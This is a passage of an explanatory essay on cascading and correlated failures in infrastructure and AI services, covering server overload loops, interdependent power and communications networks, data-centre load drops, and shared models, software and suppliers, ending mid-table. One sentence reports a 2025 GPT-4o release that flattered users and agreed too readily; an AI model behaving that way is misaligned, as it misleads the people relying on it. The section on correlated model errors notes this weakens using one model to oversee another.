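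Engineers can weaken a known feedback loop with, for example, circuit breakers, which pause calls to a failing service, or load shedding, which deliberately refuses some requests. Protecting against undiscovered loops is harder, and Bronson and colleagues called it an open problem. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues later combined queueing theory, simulation and small emulated services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. They demonstrated the method on an example much simpler than a global email service.

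### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

Microsoft's email outage involved both shifted load and a loop that blocked recovery. According to the company's final account, *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, the failure began in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email and calendar service. A hidden Windows defect, specific to Exchange Online's configuration, made these servers stop responding under heavy load.

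Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) takes the defect's history from Microsoft's earlier, preliminary report. Engineers introduced the defect in July, in an update meant to fix another problem. It caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for a resource that only one can use at a time. Microsoft's load tests missed the problem because they ran only on older, weaker servers, which have fewer processor cores competing for the lock. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

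Three ordinary conditions then coincided. About 15 hours before the main collapse, the messaging service Teams automatically moved its traffic from another gateway system to the one that Exchange used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated issue from the day before, but Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance. North American traffic was also at its daily peak. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

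The missing capacity alone gave each remaining server about 16% more work (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, as designed. Almost every one of those servers had the same defect, and the extra load made them more likely to fail in the same way. The rerouting carried the overload from one server to the next, as in the four-server example, and the shared defect made this worse. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding.

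Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracks the collapse using traffic data from many broadband providers. Exchange traffic dropped first in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC. Eight minutes later most American and Canadian locations had lost it too, and by 17:52 the failure had reached London, Brazil and India. Microsoft partitions its network to keep a failure within one region, but the partitions did not stop this one from spreading. The company blamed the spread on a separate issue.

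Microsoft's engineers received an urgent alert at 16:20 UTC, when the first users were losing access, but took until about 19:20 to establish that the high load came mainly from missing servers and not from a surge in traffic. Infoblox measured connection attempts as much as 68% above the expected level as email programs and phones kept retrying. But the lost servers mattered much more than the retries, because with four in five servers gone, even normal traffic would put five times the usual load on each remaining server.

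Retries and waiting users mattered more during the recovery, when the waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as engineers returned them to service. Responses from Microsoft stayed about 73% below the expected level. Microsoft acknowledged that its automatic recovery systems could not restore service when so many servers had stopped responding. It eventually deployed the fix to large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half a region. That approach suits this kind of failure, because a server restored alone would receive all the waiting traffic. Exchange traffic began to return at about 11:20 UTC on 13 November. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, gives 16:10 UTC as the end of the impact, almost 24 hours after it began.

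Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, and the timing supports that. Teams soon moved off the faulty gateway and kept to its normal traffic pattern, and the American peak passed, but Exchange, which had no alternative gateway, stayed down. However, the defect was still in the servers for much of the outage and may have made them easier to overwhelm, so this is not a pure case of metastable failure. The same kind of automatic move both harmed and helped Microsoft that week, first putting Teams traffic on the Exchange gateway and later taking it off.

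### Amazon's cloud and the air traffic network

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, shows the loop more clearly because engineers fixed the original fault early. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the whole event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use, had elevated errors only until 2:40 a.m., and about 80% of the outage came after that.

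The fault was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. InfoQ (2025), quoting AWS's analysis, reports that it had been hidden in the system that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's address directory. According to Kanaries, a software company, the bug left an empty record where the database's address should have been, so programs trying to make a new connection couldn't find the database.

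AWS also rents out virtual servers, and the system that manages them used DynamoDB to keep leases on the physical machines that host them. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. When it came back, the management system had so many leases to renew that it went into what Kanaries describes as congestive collapse, where a system is so overloaded that it completes almost no useful work. New virtual servers failed to start or started without working network settings.

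The failure then spread to the load balancers. Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* reports that late network updates made new servers fail their health checks, the automatic tests that decide whether a server should receive traffic. AWS stabilized the load balancers partly by switching off automatic failover, which moves traffic away from servers that seem to have failed. Microsoft's rerouting had overloaded healthy servers, whereas the risk at AWS was that the checks could treat usable servers as broken. In both cases, an automatic response that works well for a few isolated failures did harm when the failure was widespread.

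An overload of network messages also stopped air traffic across the United States on 13 November 2026. Four days later, the FAA said that a newly installed router at a remote site had overwhelmed its network, and halted further installations, as Richardson (2026) reports in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, describes a fuller explanation that the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, gave on 30 November. L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent change of one circuit from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. The network then received more messages than it could handle.

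The instability affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time, nearly five hours after it began. L3Harris has asked the router manufacturer for a software change. A flood of messages is consistent with a feedback loop but doesn't prove there was one. This explanation also comes from the contractor, which has a stake in the matter.

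### What AI use adds

AI did not cause any of these three failures. Microsoft ruled it out, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026). A race condition caused the AWS failure, and incompatible routers caused the one at the FAA. The Microsoft outage did affect an AI service, as the company's list of affected services includes its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot.

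But AI services also run on servers, and the way people build and use them could strengthen the same mechanisms. The three outages provide no measurements of this, so the figures below are calculated from assumed numbers.

Capacity is the most obvious concern. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, needs expensive chips, so a provider has good reason to keep few of them idle. The spare-capacity margin, α in Motter and Lai's model, is therefore likely to be small. Work can also need more computation when it moves to another server. A server in the middle of a long conversation often keeps its intermediate results and processes only the new message, but a server that takes over without those results must process the whole conversation again. Suppose ten servers share the load equally, each with a 20% margin, and one fails. If its work needs the same computation as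 before, each of the other nine gets 11% more load and stays within its limit. If the moved work needs three times as much computation, each gets 33% more, which exceeds the limit. Replacement servers may also be slow to start, since each must load a very large model before it can answer requests.

AI agents could increase the number of retries. An agent's task may take dozens of calls to a model, and a single failed call can stop it, so developers have to build in some kind of retry. The details make an enormous difference. Consider a task that needs 50 successful calls in a row:

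| Share of calls that fail | Average calls if the agent repeats only the failed call | Average calls if it starts the task again |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51 | 65 |
| 5% | 53 | 240 |
| 10% | 56 | 1,930 |

In practice, a time or spending limit would stop most agents long before 1,930 calls. But an agent that starts again after each failure sends much more traffic to a service just as it becomes overloaded, which is how a small overload becomes a lasting one. Agents can also keep running at hours when people stop. Connection attempts eased overnight during the Microsoft outage, but they might not for a service whose customers were mostly agents.

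Many applications can switch to a second AI provider when the first one fails. This is sensible for each application, but it can also spread an overload from one company to another. If a provider that handles half of all requests fails, and half of its traffic moves to the other providers in proportion to their size, each of them receives 50% more traffic within minutes. If the failed provider had handled a fifth of requests, the increase would be 12.5%. Competitors are therefore less likely to have enough spare capacity when a larger provider fails.

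Unlike the nodes in Motter and Lai's model, providers commonly limit how many requests each customer can send. These limits can stop a surge from bringing down the second provider, but some of the users who switched would then get no answer from either provider. Switching added to a real overload when Teams moved onto the Exchange gateway, although both systems belonged to Microsoft and the extra traffic was harmful only in combination with the defect.

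Staff capacity can also run short, as when Waymo's driverless cars had to queue for help from remote staff during a power cut. For AI services themselves, Infoblox's method could replace the assumed numbers with measured ones. Comparing connection attempts with responses during an AI provider's outage would give an estimate of how much traffic retries add, and traffic to its competitors over the same hours would show how many users had switched.

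## Failures that cross between power, communications and AI systems

Overload spreads a failure among parts that do the same job, such as the servers behind an email service. A failure can also spread between systems that do different jobs if each supplies something the other needs. For instance, power companies need computers to control the grid, and those computers need electricity. Researchers call such systems interdependent. In one well-known model, a failure that passes back and forth between two interdependent systems makes both collapse abruptly.

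### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models a power network and a communications network of equal size. Links join the nodes of each network at random, with an average of ⟨k⟩ links per node. Each power station supplies one computer, which controls that station, so if either stops, the other stops too. A node also stops working if it is cut off from the largest connected cluster of its own network.

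Suppose that ⟨k⟩ = 4 and a disaster destroys 40% of the power stations at random, which also stops their computers. Some of the surviving power stations no longer have a path to the main cluster, so they stop, and their computers stop with them. Those losses break up the communications network, where some computers that still have power become isolated and stop. Their power stations stop as well, which isolates further power stations, and so on. Solving the model's equations for this case gives the following rounds:

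| Round | Network that breaks up | Nodes still working in each network |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% |
| 1 | Power | 53% |
| 2 | Communications | 43% |
| 3 | Power | 39% |
| 5 | Power | 34% |
| 8 | Communications | 30% |
| 11 | Power | 25% |
| 13 | Power | 18% |
| 14 | Communications | 11% |
| 15 | Power | 0% |

A power network that didn't depend on computers would have stopped failing after round 1, with 53% of its stations working. From round 6 to round 10, in the middle of the cascade, fewer than 2% of the nodes fail in each round, so an observer could easily think the worst was over. If the disaster had destroyed 35% of the power stations instead of 40%, the cascade would have stopped with 46% of the nodes in each network still working.

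### Why the collapse is abrupt

Buldyrev and colleagues derived the tipping point with generating functions, but there is a shorter route to the same result. Start with a single network in which a fraction p of the nodes survives the initial disaster, and let S be the share of all nodes that end up in the working cluster. To be in the cluster, a node must survive the disaster and have at least one link to another node in the cluster. The number of such links follows a Poisson distribution with mean ⟨k⟩S, so the chance of having none is e^(−⟨k⟩S). Therefore:

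S = p(1 − e^(−⟨k⟩S))

When S is small, the right-hand side is close to p⟨k⟩S. A small cluster can therefore persist only if p⟨k⟩ is above 1, so more than 1/⟨k⟩ of the nodes must survive. As p falls towards this threshold, the cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing.

With two fully dependent networks, a node needs a link to the working cluster in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. The second condition multiplies the chance by the same factor again:

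S = p(1 − e^(−⟨k⟩S))²

For small S the right-hand side is now about p⟨k⟩²S², which is much smaller than S. If 1% of nodes have a link to the cluster in one network, only about 0.01% have one in both. A small cluster can't sustain itself, so the working cluster must be either large or absent.

The smallest possible cluster can be found by substituting x = ⟨k⟩S, which turns the equation into p⟨k⟩ = x/(1 − e^(−x))². The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at x = 1.2564, so if p⟨k⟩ is any lower, the only solution is S = 0. The surviving fraction p must therefore be at least 2.4554/⟨k⟩, and at that threshold 1.2564/⟨k⟩ of the nodes are still working.

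For ⟨k⟩ = 4, a single network keeps a working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but the two dependent networks tolerate the loss of only 38.6%. When losses are just under 38.6%, 31% of the nodes still work, and when they are just over it, none do. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, likewise describes gradual decline in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones. The thresholds are exact only for infinitely large networks. In finite networks, there is a range of losses near the threshold where collapse is a matter of chance.

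Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, protect a single network against random failures because they hold the rest together. In the model, this effect reverses when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a partner with only one or two links and stops working when that partner becomes isolated. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, interdependent networks collapse after fewer random failures when the number of links varies more between nodes.

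### When a connection helps

The communications network in this model can harm the power network but can't help it, even when it works perfectly. Real operators install communications because they do help, for example by showing that a line is overloaded in time for someone to reduce its load.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) added this benefit to a simulation of the Polish power grid, with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 lines. When a line fails, power shifts to other routes according to simplified physical laws and may overload distant lines. Every simulated minute, a control centre collects measurements from the nodes it can still reach and calculates the smallest cuts in demand and generation that would relieve the overloads.

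They disabled 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of power nodes that had a communications partner. They also tried three assumptions about what happens when one side fails:

| Assumption | Effect of more connections |
|---|---|
| Communications have batteries and survive a power failure | Grid becomes more robust |
| A communications node may fail when its area loses power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | Grid becomes more robust |
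| As above, and a failed communications node also cuts off generation and demand at its partner immediately | Grid becomes less robust |

Korkali and colleagues considered the last assumption extreme, because the industry's design standards aim to prevent this kind of dependence. When they ran a version of the Buldyrev model on the same grid, every added connection made matters worse. Whether a connection helps therefore depends mostly on what a node does when its partner fails. A substation that keeps running at its last setting when it loses contact with the control centre gets much of the benefit of the connection with little of the risk.

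*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that a moderate number of connections was safest in a different model, where connected networks share load instead of controlling each other. Adding some connections cut the chance of a large cascade in one network by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb the extra load. With too many connections, the neighbour's own overloads spread into the first network.

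These results are a good reason not to apply the figure of 2.4554 to any real grid. But in the simulation by Korkali and colleagues, the control centre always picks the best response to the readings it receives. Although it can lose contact with part of the grid, it never gets a false reading. A faulty AI controller could get false readings and make bad decisions, like the one in the invented town that trusted a stuck sensor. The simulation cannot measure the harm this would cause.

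Korkali and colleagues also suggested batteries for traffic signals on critical roads, to make transport less dependent on the power grid. A later blackout in San Francisco showed how quickly losing traffic signals could cause problems for an AI system that still had its own power.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis run on their own batteries, and their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

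The cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that a choice is safe. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages. This time so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

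San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. In its summary, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) said that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The summary does not explain how the number was reached, and Waymo's own account gives no total. If the underlying records were of stops rather than cars, a car that stalled three times would appear three times, and fewer than 1,500 cars may have been involved. It is safest to attribute the figure to the SFCTA.

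Workers had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline that first responders use, which delayed people trying to clear stalled cars.

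The failure therefore spread from the power grid to the signals, then to the cars and their remote staff, and through the blocked streets back to the crew fighting the fire that had caused the blackout. The SFCTA does not report whether blocking the crew prolonged the blackout. Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals, which would have slowed traffic even without driverless cars. Waymo has an interest in blaming the outage, but the hearing did not produce an estimate of how much of the congestion its cars caused.

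### Help that runs out when everyone asks

Remote staff can look after a large fleet of driverless cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. If one event causes many of them to need help at once, the staff can't keep up.

Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it had for each car, so this example uses invented numbers. A fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote staff, who each take a minute on average to answer a request, so together they can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 200 minutes, so the fleet makes about five requests a minute. If the requests are independent, standard queueing formulas give a 96% chance that a staff member is free when a car asks for help.

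Now a blackout affects 300 of the cars, and each of them asks for help after every ten minutes of driving. That alone would produce 30 requests a minute. A stopped car can't ask again until it has an answer, so the queue doesn't grow forever, unlike the retry loops that can keep a server overloaded. It levels off when the cars still moving produce only as many requests as the staff can answer:

| Situation | Requests a minute with all cars moving | Average wait |
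|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 5 | Under 1 second |
| Blackout affecting 30 cars | 8 | 10 seconds |
| Blackout affecting 300 cars | 34 | 32 minutes |
| Blackout affecting 300 cars, which ask once an hour | 9 | 20 seconds |

A test with 30 cars would have been reassuring. With 300 cars in the blackout, about 230 of them are standing still at any moment. The failure also spreads to parts of the city that still have power, where about 100 of the 700 cars are standing still because they wait in the same queue for the shared staff.

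Adding cars and staff in the same proportion would not help in a blackout, because a blackout raises demand in proportion to the number of cars it affects, however large the fleet is. A larger fleet does have steadier demand on an ordinary day, since independent requests average out. But this fleet makes only about 50 requests in ten minutes on such a day, with a standard deviation of about seven, so a chance surge beyond the 100 that the staff can answer is already extremely unlikely.

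To keep waits short in the large blackout, Waymo would need either more than three times as many staff, who would have little to do on most days, or cars that ask for help less often. It mainly chose the second option and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the supervisors that it had set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Fewer requests mean fewer human checks, so the change is an improvement only if the cars judge dark signals well enough on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo did not report how many of them a person had confirmed.

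Any service that relies on people to take over when automated systems fail has the same weakness. A hospital may have enough staff to run one ward on paper, and a utility enough engineers to run one pumping station by hand, but neither may have enough for several at once. To set staffing levels, planners need to estimate how many units could need help at the same time, which they can't tell from the average number of requests.

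### Data centres that leave the grid together

Blackouts stop data centres that lack backup power. The equipment that protects data centres from poor-quality power can also disturb the grid, as it did in Virginia on the evening of 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

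A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Utilities set their equipment to switch a faulted line back on automatically after a short pause, because many faults are temporary. This fault was permanent, and the equipment tried to switch the line back on three times from each end. Together with the original fault, these attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly.

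In the data centres, uninterruptible power supplies switched the computers to batteries during each dip. Many of these systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some owners had added a rule that after three dips within a minute, the building moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

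When demand drops suddenly, frequency rises because generators are producing more than customers use, and voltage rises because the lines are carrying less. In this event, the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and the voltage peaked at 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that normally supports it. No blackout followed, but grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations rather than of this much demand.

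Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. It was sensible for the utility to switch the line back on and for the data centre to move to backup power after repeated dips, but nobody had checked the two rules against each other. Perrow described this kind of unplanned interaction. Its effect was large here because data-centre companies had copied similar designs from site to site.

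### A second wave in 2026

Another 1,500 MW or so of load disconnected from the Virginia grid in February 2025, and a much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that a mechanical failure took a single 230-kilovolt line out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres using another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

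The first wave was a common-cause failure, in which many data centres reacted to the same voltage dip. Their departure then caused the second wave, which makes it a cascade. Each megawatt in the first wave led to 0.37 MW in the second, a ratio roughly equivalent to λ for this step. One event can't show whether that ratio is typical. It may well be higher after a larger first wave, since the voltage would rise further. In 2024, NERC described no second wave of this kind.

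PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, or 3.8%, which was less than the two waves combined, possibly because some data centres had already returned to the grid. Operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes (the standard allows 30), and PJM found no significant effect on reliability. As in 2024, the grid had enough flexibility to absorb the loss of demand.

Neither NERC nor PJM separated AI from other computing in the lost demand. Data centres also store files, run websites and process payments, so these events should not be called AI failures, although AI does increase the number and size of the data centres that react in this way. The computing may have continued throughout. Savalia notes that a building can switch to batteries without interrupting its work, which helps explain why the owners were slow to see a problem. The full loop, in which a data-centre failure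 disables an AI system that helps to run the grid, remains hypothetical.

### What grid authorities have done

The remedy is for data centres to "ride through" short faults, which means staying connected or returning within seconds. Dominion, the utility that serves the part of Virginia where these events happened, now requires its largest new customers to ride through at least six attempts to switch a line back on, each lasting 50 to 70 milliseconds. That closely matches the events of July 2024. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) sets out a broader proposal for PJM, under which a data centre would have to return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering from a deep dip. It also lists the rule of another utility, AEP, which requires customers to ride through only two voltage disturbances in a row, so a data centre that disconnects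 at the third would still comply.

NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, lists seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting data centres' protection settings, modelling what happens if many data centres disconnect at once, and installing instruments to record how they respond to faults. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for not taking the actions. An earlier alert had found that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks.

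Regulators are preparing binding rules for large computing sites. A Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) order dated six days before the July event, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until 31 December to submit its first standards for these sites. The drafts that NERC (2026) published for comment cover technical data, communication with grid operators and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the drafts passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November, as Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

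NERC's first standards will not set minimum ride-through requirements, though. PJM expects those in 2027. Coordination would address the conflict between the utility's reclosing and the data centres' counters, but a building could still disconnect from the grid too early during a single fault, as PJM thinks happened in July 2026.

Texas has had a ride-through rule in force since 1 August 2026, but it exempts data centres that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025. Older buildings may be hard to change. Savalia writes that some need new software from their suppliers or a redesign that would take years, and that some simply can't ride through a fault. The owner also pays for the changes while the grid gets most of the benefit, so there is little reason to expect many owners of exempt buildings to make them voluntarily.

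## One fault in many places: shared models, software and suppliers

Engineers usually add a backup in case a component fails. But a backup does little against a shared cause of failure, such as the voltage dip that made many of Virginia's data centres disconnect from the grid at the same time.

### What a backup is worth

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in 1975 for nuclear plants. Each unit fails with probability p. A fraction β (beta) of those failures comes from causes that hit every unit at once, and the rest are independent. Two units therefore fail together with probability

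P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.001, the chance that every unit fails is:

| Units | β = 0 (independent) | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At β = 0.1, a second unit makes total failure only about ten times less likely, and a third adds almost nothing. Making each unit ten times more reliable makes a pair with β = 0.1 only ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times for an independent pair.

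IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, gives values of β between roughly 0.5% and 10% for hardware. For a software bug, β can be close to 100%, because two copies of a program that receive the same input usually make the same mistake. Running the invented town's pump controller on two computers would protect the town from a broken power supply but not from a flaw in the controller's model.

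The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit or none. Operators can seldom measure β well, since joint failures are rare. The model is still a useful check on any claim that two backups make a system a million times safer.

### One algorithm for every employer

Monoculture can also cause harm when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. An example with invented numbers illustrates the result.

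Two firms each want one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is any good. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A human reviewer ranks the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. An algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. The firms' reviewers make independent mistakes, but firms that use the algorithm see the same ranking. Each firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is:

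| | Other firm uses a reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a reviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good applicant, instead of 44% if both use their own reviewers. Two firms with the same ranking hire its top two applicants, so the good applicant gets a job 85% of the time. With two reviewers, the good applicant gets a job 88% of the time, because if one reviewer misjudges an applicant, the other reviewer still judges that applicant independently.

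Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong. But in the example, a shared algorithm that put the good applicant in its top two more than 88% of the time would beat the reviewers. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about algorithms that are slightly better than the people they replace, and less so about ones that are much better.

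Applicants may care more about being rejected everywhere. If five employers each reject 30% of applicants independently, only 0.24% of applicants are rejected by all five, but if the five share one system, 30% are. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether sharing components makes such repeated failures more common. On standard datasets for studying fairness, sharing training data reliably made models fail the same individuals more often. Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) then examined commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning*. Some people were misclassified by every available system, and when one system improved, it mostly helped people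 whom a competitor already classified correctly.

Using a variety of models does not have to reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research by Marx, Black and their colleagues on "model multiplicity", in which several equally accurate models for the same task give different predictions for some individuals. Many tasks have such models, but standard training rarely takes advantage of them. The paper also cites Peng and Garg (2024), who found that monoculture can help applicants identify viable matches, although it makes outcomes more variable for high-risk people.

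### Do different models make different mistakes?

AI models bought from different developers may still fail on the same occasions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. An operator who used one of these models to check another would get no warning in 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

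Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct answer, and the leaderboard will count this as a shared error.

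*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a broader objection. To say that models agree too much, a researcher must decide how much agreement independent models would show, and which models and questions to compare. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and two models each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. Each model is wrong 30% of the time overall, and multiplying the two error rates suggests that both will be wrong on 9% of questions. The true figure is 13%, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

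This matters for explaining the overlap, but it matters less to an operator who wants a backup. Both models are still wrong on 13% of questions, whether the cause is shared training data or hard questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning as possible reasons, and notes signs that some answers had leaked into the training data. However, it defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Every model faces the same outcome, so their errors on a question can't have opposite signs. If half the answers were yes, two forecasters who knew nothing and guessed independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have an error correlation of about 0.86. That baseline is higher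 than the reported figures, so they can't show by themselves that the three models share a flaw.

Copies of a single model tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) records whether each forecast was right or wrong on 50 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.68 between copies. The average of N forecasts with correlation ρ is about as reliable as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts, so ten copies were about as reliable as 1.4 independent ones. Adding more copies could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.5. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one model alone, but the difference is within the margin of error.

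### A shared update: CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new type of detection rule had 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. Earlier rules, including those used in tests, accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never read the missing value. The July update contained a rule that required it, which made Falcon read past the end of its list of values. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, this error crashed the whole machine.

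CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. A spare server did not help if it also ran Falcon and was switched on at the time. For this fault, β was effectively 1 among the machines that received the update. CrowdStrike later began to release such updates in stages.

AI did not cause that failure, but companies that host AI models also update them centrally. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT users could not keep the previous version as a backup. The service stayed up throughout, so a monitor that checked only for outages would have missed the problem.

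### A shared language: PHP

A shared flaw can also go unnoticed until someone exploits it. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

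The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that the fixes covered four release branches, from 8.2 to 8.5, so keeping a backup on an older supported version would probably not have protected a website. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before then too. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that someone published a working attack online that week and that security agencies told operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline.

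The precautions themselves caused disruption. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

The shared language created the exposure, but it also made fixes quick to distribute because one team could write them for everyone. Operators still had to install them, and according to InfoQ, some spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP.

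### Shared computing: 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. The companies confirmed the following, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*:

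| Company | Time of trouble (UTC) | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | About 13:23 to 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
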